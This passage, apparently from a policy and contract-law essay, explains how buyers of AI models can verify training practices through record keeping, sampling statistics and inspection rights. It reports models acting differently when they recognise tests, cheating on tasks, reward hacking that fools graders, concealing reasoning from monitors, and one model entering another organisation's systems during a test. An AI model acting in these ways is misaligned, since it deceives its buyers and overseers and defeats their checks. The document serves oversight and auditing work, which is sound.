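In all of these games, the flaw was in the model from the start. It would be more awkward if a model behaved well in tests because it detects that they are tests. Models are now quite good at this, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports scores above 0.75 for 12 models on 13 benchmarks, and cites earlier work in which the best score on tasks for AI agents was 0.95.

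Models don't always mention it when they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and found that each represented tests and real use differently in its internal activity. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness in Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness it put into words, so someone reading only the chain of thought would have missed most of it.

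Awareness matters only if it affects behaviour, and until recently the evidence that it does came mainly from models like o3. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment on current models. The task offered a tempting way to cheat, and some versions began with a line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 57% to 53% in Claude Fable 5.1 and from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2. The experiment was a few days' work and tested only one added line, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a buyer whose tests are easy to recognise as tests could underestimate Fable 5.2's rate of cheating by a factor of about five.

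Anthropic's figures are consistent with a change of this kind but don't show its size. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the company examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of being tested seemed to shape a choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the system card gives little idea of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A buyer who reads the card therefore can't correct for the effect.

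It would be a mistake to require the developer to train this awareness away. During reinforcement learning that included no alignment tasks, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, so the awareness seems to be a by-product of ordinary training. OpenAI warns that training directly against such reasoning could merely teach a model to hide it, as Baker and colleagues found when they penalised talk of cheating.

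Buyers can run each test themselves with and without a line that identifies it as a test, as peralice did, and treat a large gap in results as a warning. A small gap is only weak reassurance, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Buyers can also build tests from their own past work, which is harder to distinguish from real use than a public benchmark. The US government's right to test the system its employees use is valuable partly for this reason. Editing the model's reasoning or suppressing its internal signs of test awareness would be more informative, but both need the developer's cooperation.

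### The case for buying on performance alone

Some buyers may reasonably decide to ignore training. A bank, for example, wants its customers to get honest answers and has no interest of its own in how the developer achieves this. A performance specification leaves the method to the developer, who knows most about it, keeps the buyer from impliedly warranting that method under *Spearin*, and still makes sense after methods change. The buyer can also check whether the specification is met without seeing confidential information. If a filter catches nearly all of a badly trained model's dishonest answers, the product may still serve the bank well.

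For common lies that the buyer can check, this argument is mostly right. An AI agent that handles invoices will sometimes report that it has finished a job when it hasn't. The bank can compare thousands of these reports with its own payment records every month and claim a refund if too many are false. The model has no test to recognise because this is real work, and the bank can use its records to prove its case.

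The argument is much weaker for lies that are rare and expensive. If an agent makes a million payments a year and conceals a serious mistake once in every 100,000, the bank will have ten such incidents a year. The bank would need about 300,000 independent tests with no lies to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. Even then, the result holds only if the agent behaves the same way when it believes nobody is checking. A scheming model would lie in exactly the cases where the bank has no records to check its claims against.

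Evidence about training is also weak here, since nobody knows which methods reliably prevent scheming, but its weaknesses differ from those of output tests. A model that recognises every test can pass them all, but it can't change a log from months earlier that shows its developer rewarding it for deception. That extra evidence is probably not worth negotiating over for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. If the product is an agent that can move money unsupervised, the buyer should want both a limit on measurable lies and enough of the training record to look for the causes of lies that the tests miss.

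## Training records and how many to check

A log showing that a developer rewarded deception is useful only if someone kept it and someone else can find the relevant part among many millions of episodes. Developers have also been wrong about what their logs contained. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it emerged that graders at both Anthropic and OpenAI had received reasoning text that the companies meant to keep from them. In one case, this happened in about 8% of episodes.

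### The records each duty needs

The duties on reward design and honesty depend on six kinds of record.

| Record | Duties that need it | When to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Code and instructions for graders and filters | All of them | Before first use and at every change |
| Exact grader inputs | Ban on grading reasoning, honesty method | As each grader runs |
| Environment versions | Register, cap on outcome-only scoring, limit on hacking | Before first use and at every change |
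| Run configurations | Register, cap on outcome-only scoring, honesty effort | At the start of a run and at every change |
| Data lists for fine-tuning | Ban on grading reasoning (if it extends to filters), register | Before fine-tuning starts |
| Episodes with their scores | Cap on outcome-only scoring, limit on hacking, honesty method | As each grader runs |

Grader code and exact grader inputs are different records, because the code shows what the developer meant a grader to receive, which can differ from what it did receive. The two differed in every incident below. An environment version should include the tools, files and starting state, so that someone can rerun the task. Without them, nobody could later confirm that a login page had come with no password.

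A configuration holds a run's settings, such as the number of episodes per training step and how often the run drew on each environment. The percentages in a register come from these settings. A data list identifies each fine-tuning example, the model that produced it and the filters it passed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, shows why the filters matter. The company states that it does not train against the chain of thought, with two exceptions: an error, and some fine-tuning examples from earlier models that had passed through filters with access to the reasoning. The second exception would breach a ban on such training that extends to filters.

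Episodes take up the most space, but probably not enough to excuse a frontier developer from keeping them. Redwood Research has guessed that reinforcement learning for one recent OpenAI model might have involved ten trillion tokens. At about four bytes of text per token, that is 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Screenshots from computer-use tasks would add a lot, and a developer could reasonably keep only a random sample of those. It should choose the sample before anyone looks at the episodes.

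### How long to keep them

Fixing a record means storing a copy that nobody can change unnoticed, for instance by giving an outsider a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The copy must be kept long enough for faults to be found, which can take months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into another organisation's systems during a test in January 2026, which the company found in August. The 90-day retention period in GSA's March draft would have been far too short in that case.

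Old runs also matter because new models learn from old ones. Opus 4.6 began its training on reasoning text from earlier Claude models, largely Opus 4.5, according to Anthropic. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, and the chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A retention term should therefore follow the chain:

> The Developer shall keep the records listed in Schedule D for every training run that produced the Model or another of the Developer's models whose outputs the Developer used to train the Model. The Developer shall keep these records until four years after the Buyer stops using the Model.

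The four-year retention period should match the time the buyer has to bring a claim. Some episodes may contain data from users who later ask the developer to delete it, so the term needs an exception that allows deletion but requires the developer to keep a note of what it removed. The term also can't bring back records that no longer exist, so for a finished model the buyer should ask for a warranty that lists which records the developer still has.

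If episodes are kept longer, a better judge could also catch reward hacks that the original monitor missed. Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on known reward hacks, and it caught about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe problem. It was unreliable on some others, including one in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

### Anthropic's three disclosures

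The earliest case came to light when METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that the model had received no negative reward for reasoning about misbehaviour such as scheming or reward hacking. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

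METR had also arranged to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It completed one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. Interviews can reveal that a company is hiding what its staff know, but they are unlikely to reveal errors that the staff haven't noticed.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought) attributes the Opus 4 case to unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training. By December 2025 the policy was explicit. Anthropic (2025) clarified in an addition to its Opus 4.5 system card that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought.

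The card for the next model, Opus 4.6, reported an exception in February 2026. A technical error had let reasoning text affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. Anthropic said that these episodes came disproportionately from later in training, and that all of them involved a simulated user asking for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

Two months later, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error. The reward code had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced the problem to computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so in the February card Anthropic had disclosed only the smaller of two errors affecting Opus 4.6. The company described where both errors occurred but not how it found them.

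Anthropic doesn't know whether the larger error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, though it considers some effect plausible. A program that checks the totals in a spreadsheet will ignore any reasoning text it receives, but some of the graders were models trained to judge answers, and these could well have given a lower score to an attempt whose reasoning mentioned a plan to cheat.

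The Opus 4.6 card describes a test that told models to carry out a harmful side task without arousing suspicion. Opus 4.5 referred to the task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Anthropic suggested that training on earlier models' reasoning might help explain why these newer models don't reliably mention such tasks. The card did not mention the larger error, which might also have contributed. Nobody can determine the cause from the published figures, because Opus 4.6 differs from Opus 4.5 in many other ways.

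Redwood Research speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel, that any of them could have exposed the reasoning, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken someone a few hours, and that a process to catch most such faults before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are outsiders' guesses, but even ten times as much work would be small for a frontier developer.

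### OpenAI's disclosure and Redwood's review

The same piece by Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this pressure, and OpenAI also believed it had done so. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* discussed the company's recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and described avoiding direct training pressure on reasoning as an ongoing commitment. In late April, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restated the aim of avoiding strong pressure of this kind. In May, OpenAI disclosed that graders had received the chain of thought in up to 3.8% of samples for some of its models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

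OpenAI found the problem by building a system that automatically detects this kind of grading and running it on past training runs. It shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, which responded with *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to the review, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI then ran several tests to see whether this had made the models' reasoning less informative.

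- It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders that could not see it but had slightly different instructions.
- It tracked a monitorability score, which measures how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training.
- It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and saw no effect on the score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
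- It graded reasoning on purpose in separate experiments, to see how much grading it takes to change the text. All but one of these used more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer, Buck Shlegeris, judged that the tests removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Given the test results, the exposure is unlikely to have had a large effect.

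Redwood disputed whether the tests could detect a small effect. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, in which case a further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning would not stand out. In the review's hypothetical example, a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and a grader marks it down only then. With 1.5% of attempts affected, that is about one attempt in 67,000. Over a very long run, the model might still learn to stop mentioning the wish, and its monitorability score would stay the same. Shlegeris estimated a chance of about 3% that the training had suppressed talk of power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying.

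He couldn't rule this out because it depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which is a commercial secret. The deliberate experiments gave reassuring results for the properties they measured, but training might change rare admissions at a different speed. He also warned against focusing too much on this one fault. Training on earlier models' outputs, or rewarding answers in ways that also affect the reasoning, could plausibly matter more than a small amount of accidental grading.

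### Honest promises that turn out false

If OpenAI had given a customer the draft warranty on chain-of-thought grading for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, the warranty would have been false when it was signed. Nothing suggests that OpenAI knew. Its staff were working to prevent such grading, and informed outsiders believed they had succeeded. The buyer would still have had a claim under the warranty, but might have had none under a promise of reasonable efforts.

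The warranty gives developers a reason not to scan their old runs, because a scan would reveal breaches that they could otherwise truthfully say they didn't know about. The contract should therefore require the developer to scan those runs and report what it finds, preferably before signature. It should also treat faults that the developer reports more leniently than those an assessor discovers.

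### How many episodes to check

An assessor who wants to check the search can draw episodes at random and read exactly what the grader received. The calculation is the one for a clean honesty test, solved for the number of draws instead of the rate. If a share $f$ of episodes has the fault, a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty episode takes $n$ draws, where

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

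For small $f$, this is roughly $3/f$. Redwood Research suggests that reading 100 random inputs would probably have caught Anthropic's larger error, and the formula supports this.

| Fault | Share of episodes | Episodes needed for 95% detection | Chance that 100 episodes reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | 36 | 99.98% |
| OpenAI's highest figure | 3.8% | 78 | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 199 | 78% |
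| A possible contract tolerance | 0.1% | 2,995 | 10% |
| The smaller fault in Opus 4.6, at most | 0.01% | About 30,000 | 1% |

The formula assumes that the reader recognises the fault every time. Redwood points out that someone who doesn't know that graders should not receive reasoning may see it in a grader's input and not recognise it as a fault. A reader who notices only half of the faulty inputs needs to check 74 episodes instead of 36.

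If the contract allows up to 0.1% of episodes to violate the ban, finding one faulty episode in the sample is not enough to prove a breach. The assessor can then identify the grader responsible and use the full log to count every episode it scored while the fault was present. The developer therefore needs to keep both the exact inputs and the totals.

If the log holds both the reasoning and the grader input for each episode, a program can search every grader input for the reasoning, so the assessor doesn't need to take a sample. This works for reasoning that reaches the grader word for word, but summaries and translations are harder to detect. The assessor also may not have permission to run software on the whole log.

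### Faults that cluster

A random sample works equally well whether faults are spread evenly or bunched together, but people often sample whatever is convenient. An assessor who read 36 episodes from coding environments would have missed the error in Mythos Preview, which was in computer use, office tasks and science. One who sampled only the first month of a run could easily miss a fault that appeared near the end.

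Bunching can also let the assessor check a few episodes from each environment instead of a very large sample overall, because a bug in one environment's code tends to affect many of that environment's episodes. This is stratified sampling, in which the assessor divides the log into groups, or strata, and samples each one.

In a training run with 1,000 task families, one family might supply 0.02% of the episodes and have a bug that exposes the reasoning in half of them. Faulty episodes would then make up 0.01% of the run, and a simple random sample would need about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of including one. Sampling five episodes from each family, or 5,000 in all, would have a 97% chance, because the chance of drawing five clean episodes from the affected family is $0.5^5$, or about 3%.

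If the bug affected only the last tenth of the family's episodes, five draws would find it 41% of the time. The assessor could instead take five episodes from the last tenth of each family and five from the rest, for a total of 10,000 episodes. This would almost certainly catch the bug. Redwood similarly suggests concentrating some auditing on especially influential parts of training, such as the end.

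Stratified samples need more careful arithmetic, because they over-represent small groups. To estimate the overall rate, the assessor has to weight each group by its size:

$$\hat{f} = \sum_h W_h \hat{f}_h$$

where $W_h$ is the share of all episodes in group $h$ and $\hat{f}_h$ is the rate in the sample from that group. If a group with 90% of the episodes has no faults in 50 draws, and a group with 10% has 25 faults in 50 draws, a quarter of the sample is faulty but the estimated rate is only 5%. A contract with a percentage limit should specify the weighted figure.

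The groups would normally come from the register of graders and environments, so the register also has to be detailed and complete. If it listed everything as "coding", the assessor would have only one group, and if it omitted a family, the assessor would draw no records from that family.

### Changing only the reasoning

Reading a grader's inputs shows whether it received the chain of thought, but not whether the chain of thought affected the score. To test this directly, Redwood Research proposes changing the reasoning in a logged episode, keeping the actions and answer the same, and having the grader score it again. If the grader is otherwise predictable and the score changes, the reasoning must have affected it.

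In the median task, the original reasoning might describe a careful plan. The tester could replace it with "I'll find the hidden tests and copy the answers" while keeping the same honest program. A grader that runs four tests would give the same score, but a grader model that could read the reasoning might well give a lower one.

The tester should insert the kinds of statement a grader would be most likely to punish. Rewording the plan politely would reveal nothing about a grader that reacts only to admissions of cheating, or to talk of power as in Redwood's imagined case. The tester must also make the change before any other software handles the reasoning. If a separate system summarizes the reasoning for the grader and the tester alters only the final input, the grader will still receive the old summary and the test will miss its effect.

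Grader models can give different scores to identical attempts, so the tester first has to measure that variation. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\delta$ is the average change that the tester wants to detect, then for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the grader must score each version about

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

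times. With scores out of ten that vary by one point, a change of one point takes 16 scorings of each version, and a change of a tenth of a point takes 1,600. Redwood Research also considers a grader that mostly ignores the reasoning but shifts its score by one point 1% of the time. If the shifts all go in the same direction, the average change is a hundredth of a point, and detecting it would take about 160,000 scorings. A developer could automate that, though an assessor with a week's access probably could not.

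A negative result doesn't excuse a breach, because the draft warranty forbids giving graders the reasoning even if it doesn't affect their scores. The test is more useful for judging how serious a breach was and for finding routes by which reasoning reaches graders that someone reading the code would miss. Developers can also run it on each new environment before training starts, when there are no episodes from the run to sample. It works on filters too, by measuring changes in the decision to keep or discard an example instead of changes in the score.

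### Missing and selected records

All these methods assume that the assessor is sampling from the whole log, but a developer may not know where all of it is. When Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had reached real computer systems during security tests, it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts it believed could have involved internet access, and reported three incidents. The AI-driven search that selected those transcripts had missed a further set, which contained the January incident. Anthropic noticed this only while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automated filter to flag 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other incidents of similar severity.

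No sample of the original 141,000 could have revealed the fourth incident. An assessor can catch some such gaps by comparing totals. If a run's configuration specifies 20,000 training steps with 4,096 episodes each, the log should hold 81.92 million episodes. If it holds 78 million, nearly 5% are missing, enough to hide any of OpenAI's faults completely. The comparison works only if the developer has recorded how many attempts it discarded before training on the rest.

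Deliberate selection is harder to detect. Even if 8% of episodes contain a fault, a developer that picks the sample itself can easily supply 36 clean ones. The assessor should therefore choose the sample at random after the developer has finalized the records, and the developer should not know in advance which episodes will be chosen.

The same concern applies to a developer's own account of a fault. Redwood Research thought OpenAI's analysis looked very reasonable if the missing details all favoured the company, but found the evidence "absolutely not convincing" if OpenAI had reported only what supported its conclusion. Redwood did not accuse OpenAI of selective reporting, and OpenAI had added answers to the most important questions when Redwood raised them. But a buyer in a dispute may have to assume selective reporting, since the developer then has money at stake.

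A contract can make gaps costly by shifting the burden of proof, much as the law does for the second carrier of damaged goods:

> If records are missing for more than 1% of the episodes in any task family, the Developer must prove that no grader for that family received the Model's chain of thought.

The 1% allows for ordinary losses such as a failed disk. Measuring it by family matters because the smaller fault in Opus 4.6 involved one kind of task and fewer than one episode in 10,000, so a developer could lose all of those episodes and still have more than 99.99% of its log.

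## Rights to inspect a developer's training records

An assessor can sample a training log only if the developer gives access to it. A buyer can demand documents in a lawsuit, but a US court will generally expect the buyer to first allege enough facts to make a breach plausible, and a buyer who has seen no records may be unable to do that. The contract therefore has to give the buyer a right to inspect the records before a dispute starts.

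### What the right has to settle

A workable right settles whose records it covers, which ones, when the inspection happens, who carries it out, who pays and what stays confidential. A draft might read:

> Within 60 days of signature, and once a year after that while the Buyer uses the Model, the Developer shall let an independent assessor read the records in Schedule D, including any that its contractors hold. The assessor chooses the sample. The assessor may tell the Buyer whether each training warranty is true and describe the evidence for any breach, but may disclose nothing else. The Buyer pays for the inspection unless the assessor finds a breach.

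The draft mentions contractors because developers buy some of their training environments from outside firms, which may hold the grader code. Schedule D should list kinds of record, since the parties could argue over every request under a phrase like "relevant records". For a finished model, the inspection soon after signature is the most valuable. Advance notice does little harm if an outsider already holds fingerprints of the records, because the developer can't alter them unnoticed.

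Who pays for inspections affects how often they happen. If the customer always pays, a small customer will probably never use the right. If the developer always pays, it has to budget for an inspection by every customer and will resist granting the right at all.

### What each federal purchasing route allows

Whether a US agency can get the right to inspect training records depends heavily on how it buys. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for government contracts. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, the procurement law specialist Jessica Tillipman describes five common purchasing routes.

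| Route | Where the terms come from | Room for an inspection right |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase (FAR Part 12) | The seller's standard terms | The agency can ask, but the seller can refuse or charge extra |
| Upgrade to an existing software licence | The existing licence | The agency would have to reopen the whole deal |
| Order from a GSA schedule | Terms GSA negotiated for all agencies | The ordering agency can change little |
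| Negotiated contract (FAR Part 15) | Negotiation under the FAR | Wide, but the process is slow |
| Other transaction agreement | Negotiation outside the FAR | Whatever the parties agree |

Agencies most often buy AI through commercial purchases. Part 12 limits the government's demands in these purchases to what is customary in the market, and private customers don't customarily inspect graders. The National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026), a guide for companies buying AI, recommends audit rights over security and data processing, and warranties about the source and accuracy of training data, but it doesn't mention rewards or graders. An agency that asked to read grader inputs would be asking for more than the guide advises private companies to request.

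Tillipman argues that commercial buying methods make it hard for a developer to limit how the government uses a model, and also make it hard for the government to get transparency, audit rights and safeguards against dependence on one supplier. She considers the second problem more serious.

The argument for commercial buying is that it is faster and attracts more sellers. The White House budget office (OMB 2026) wants agencies to judge purchasing by how quickly it delivers new capabilities rather than by how well people handle paperwork. GSA's AI clause also shows that the government can add some special terms when it buys commercial models. But the clause's right to documents probably doesn't cover grader code, so Tillipman seems to be right about training records.

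An agency also needs staff who can use its rights. Tillipman's *Governance as a “Blocker”* examines the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which made "model objectivity" a main criterion for purchases but gave contracting officers no method for checking it. Meanwhile, retirements, buyouts and job cuts were shrinking the purchasing workforce.

Part 15 gives an agency the most room to negotiate within the FAR, though agencies often avoid it for AI because of the delay. Other transaction agreements, which agencies use for research, prototypes and some production, are more flexible. In 2025 the Pentagon signed such agreements, worth up to $200 million each, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. An agency could write a full inspection right into one of these agreements. Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) explains that they are not covered by the Contract Disputes Act, the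 usual route for resolving federal contract disputes, so the agency would also have to include a way to enforce the right.

### How far the standard audit clause reaches

Contracts negotiated under FAR Part 15 usually contain a standard audit clause, *52.215-2 Audit and Records-Negotiation* (2020). It defines records as data of any type in any form, which would include grader code and logged episodes, but it limits the purposes for which the government may examine them.

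Most of those purposes concern money. If the government pays a contractor's costs or hourly rates, its auditors may examine whatever shows those costs. If the contractor had to certify its cost or pricing data, they may examine the records behind the figures. When an agency pays a developer for time and materials to fine-tune a model, for example, the auditors could check the staff's hours and computing use. They might learn that a reinforcement learning run took place, but not whether its graders received the chain of thought.

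The clause also gives the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, access to "directly pertinent records" of transactions related to the contract, and a right to interview current employees about those transactions. A developer would argue that its training records aren't directly pertinent because it trained the model before the contract existed, and for every customer. That argument is strong for an off-the-shelf model and weaker for a custom one. The Comptroller General's right of access also doesn't require the contractor to keep any record it wouldn't otherwise keep.

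Under a less obvious but possibly more useful paragraph of the audit clause, the contracting officer may audit the records supporting any cost, funding or performance reports the contract requires, to check both the figures and the contractor's procedures for producing them. An agency could require an annual performance report that gives the rate of rewarded hacking and the share of episodes in which a grader received reasoning text. The logged episodes would then be supporting records, open to audit until three years after final payment. A court might not accept this reading, since "performance" could mean only work done under the contract. The contract should therefore state that the report covers the model's training and that the logged episodes are supporting records.

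Commercial purchases generally omit this clause. They have relied on one paragraph of another clause, 52.212-5, for the Comptroller General's access, but that clause's future is unclear. Mondaq's *FAR Council Issues Rewrites to FAR Parts 8 and 12* reports that an August 2025 rewrite deleted 52.212-5. But an early 2026 government notice, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Extension Proposed for Government Contractor Audit Record Rules*, still listed it as a basis for examining records.

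The two can coexist because the government is rewriting the whole FAR in stages. Agencies first adopted new versions of each part as temporary deviations, and formal rulemaking began in June 2026. *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*, from the law firm Wiley, warns that a contractor may hold contracts under the original rules, the deviations and eventually the final rules. Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the government proposed a second set of rules in September, with a third to follow. The second set includes Parts 12 and 15.

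The executive order behind the overhaul also requires that any rule not mandated by statute expire after five years, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). An agency negotiating a training audit should therefore write out the terms in full instead of citing the number of a clause that may expire.

### Buying through a reseller

These rights help little if the agency's contract is with a company that didn't train the model. The agency can inspect a reseller's books, but they will show what the reseller paid for access to the model, not how the developer trained it. Claude reached classified military networks through a system run by the contractor Palantir, separately from Anthropic's own agreement with the Pentagon. As Tillipman points out, an arrangement like this can spread rights across several contracts, and the contract that matters may be the one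 between the integrator and the developer.

The buyer can still ask the reseller for a warranty about the training. If the warranty is false, the reseller owes damages even though it had no way of knowing. This moves the loss to the reseller but produces no evidence about the training, and a small reseller may be unable to pay.

A flow-down term obliges a contractor to put the same duty into its subcontracts. For example, contractors must include FAR 52.215-2 in larger subcontracts that require the subcontractor to provide the kinds of report described above. If an integrator's subcontract required the developer to report on training, it would also have to include the audit right.

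The developer's duty might then run only to the integrator, however, and an integrator that depends on the developer for its product has little reason to enforce it. The buyer should be able to enforce the right itself:

> Before delivery, the Reseller shall obtain the Developer's signed agreement that the Buyer may exercise the inspection right directly and enforce it in the Buyer's own name.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained that the major developers do not negotiate their standard terms, so many resellers would fail to get that signature. A large cloud platform such as Microsoft's has more leverage and could negotiate a single inspection right for all its customers. If nobody can get the signature, the buyer at least learns before paying that it won't be able to check the promise.

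### What banks in Europe can demand

Banks in the European Union start from a much stronger position because the law requires certain supplier contracts to include inspection rights. The rule is in *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022) of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks, insurers and other financial firms.

Article 30 sets basic terms for all technology service contracts, such as where the supplier will process data and when the customer can terminate. It adds stricter terms if the service supports a "critical or important" function. The contract must then give the bank a right to monitor the supplier's performance continuously, which includes "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The bank, a third party it appoints and its regulator can all use these rights and take copies on site of relevant documents that are critical to the supplier's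 operations. The supplier must cooperate fully, and no other contract or internal policy may interfere with these rights.

| | FAR 52.215-2 | DORA Article 30 (critical functions) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose records | The contractor's and some subcontractors' | The technology supplier's |
| Which records | Mainly those on costs, prices and required reports | Those needed to monitor the supplier's performance |
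| When | At reasonable times, until three years after final payment | Throughout the service, with details of the frequency |
| By whom | The contracting officer and the Comptroller General | The bank, its appointee and its regulator |
| At whose cost | Not stated | Not stated |
| Other customers' interests | Not covered | The parties can agree another form of assurance |

DORA was written with outages and security breaches in mind, not the graders used in model training. A bank that uses a model to approve payments could argue that it can't monitor the model's performance without knowing whether training rewarded deception. The supplier would reply that performance means the service it provides now, not how it built the product. The word "unrestricted" might not settle the dispute, because it describes the access and not what the bank may inspect, so a bank that wants training records should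 name them in the contract.

EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, published a question from someone who found the word "very troublesome" and thought it contradicted other rules. Article 30 softens the requirement somewhat. If an inspection would affect other clients' rights, the bank and the supplier can agree on alternative assurance. A very small financial firm can also agree to leave the inspection to an independent third party that the supplier appoints.

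EU banks probably gain more bargaining power from their legal obligation to secure inspection rights than from the wording of their clauses, and AI buyers in other sectors lack that obligation. A cloud provider that refuses inspection can't wait for a less demanding bank, because every bank in the EU needs the same right for its critical functions.

### Sharing one inspection among many buyers

Cloud providers objected that they could not host auditors from every customer on different dates. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they argued that so many visits would be expensive, hard to coordinate and a security risk.

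The European Banking Authority (EBA) issues guidance to banks and their regulators. Its 2017 guidance let a bank audit a provider jointly with the provider's other clients, or rely on recognised certifications and audit reports, as RPC's *EBA encourages banks to pool their resources for cloud audits* explains. The EBA kept both options in its 2019 guidelines. *Guidelines on outsourcing* (Rummel, 2019) describes pooled audits that the clients carry out themselves or give to a third party they appoint. The bank must consider the burden on the provider and avoid creating material risks for other clients. Certifications and the provider's own reports can help, but a bank should not rely solely on them over time.

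The EBA has since proposed replacing these guidelines with a version that covers only non-technology services, because DORA now covers technology (EBA, 2025). Article 30 of DORA still allows banks to pool inspections, because several banks can appoint the same third party.

Pooled audits would suit model training even better than cloud computing. Each cloud customer has its own data and settings, so an audit for one may reveal little about another's. A developer's training run is the same for every customer who uses that version of the model. Suppose 50 buyers each want a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 0.1% of episodes. Their assessors would read about 150,000 episodes in total if they worked separately, but would need only 2,995 if they worked together.

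AI buyers who share one assessor would need nearly identical warranties, because the assessor can't report on 50 different definitions of reward hacking. Each buyer would also need permission to use the report in its own dispute. Customers who don't contribute would still benefit if the inspection made the developer more careful, so some would wait for others to pay. Competition law may limit how closely rival firms can coordinate their purchasing. If the assessor misses a fault, every buyer in the pool misses it, which is a good reason to change assessors from time to time.

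Outside finance, no regulator requires anyone to join an inspection pool. GSA could act as a pool for federal agencies, since agencies that order from its schedules get the terms it negotiates. A group of European banks could also be the first to conduct inspections. If their inspections became normal commercial practice, a US agency could ask for the same inspection rights under Part 12 without going beyond what is customary.

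### Trade secrets

Developers would object that inspections expose trade secrets. Graders and training environments take a lot of work to build, and some large customers develop competing models. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out inspection, because a company can generally show a trade secret to someone who is legally bound to keep it confidential without losing legal protection for it.

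A narrow inspection right also exposes much less than developers may fear. To find out whether graders received reasoning text, an assessor needs the exact grader inputs and the code that assembled them, but not the model's weights.

Confidentiality is harder to reconcile with the buyer's need for proof. If the assessor reads the records at the developer's office and takes no copies, the buyer may have only the assessor's account as evidence in a later dispute. Article 30 partly addresses this by including a right to take copies. A developer that won't allow this could deposit sealed copies with an escrow agent, who would release them only to a court or arbitrator. Courts can restrict who reads confidential evidence, and arbitration is usually private.

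### Turning a system card into a warranty

Some buyers have too little leverage to get any inspection. They could ask the developer to stand behind what it has already published. Many commercial contracts exclude promises made outside the contract, so a system card may have no contractual force unless a term like this one includes it:

> The Developer warrants that, at the date of this contract, the statements about training in the Model's system card are true and not misleading by omission.

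This requires no new documents and reveals no secrets. Covering omissions matters because a true statement can still mislead. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed only the smaller of the two errors that had exposed the model's reasoning to graders, so a warranty that covered only the truth of its statements might have given a buyer no claim.

The buyer may get the evidence free from the developer's own announcements. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced their larger accidental grading problems, and a customer with this warranty could have relied on those announcements. However, liability would also make a developer less willing to announce later problems.

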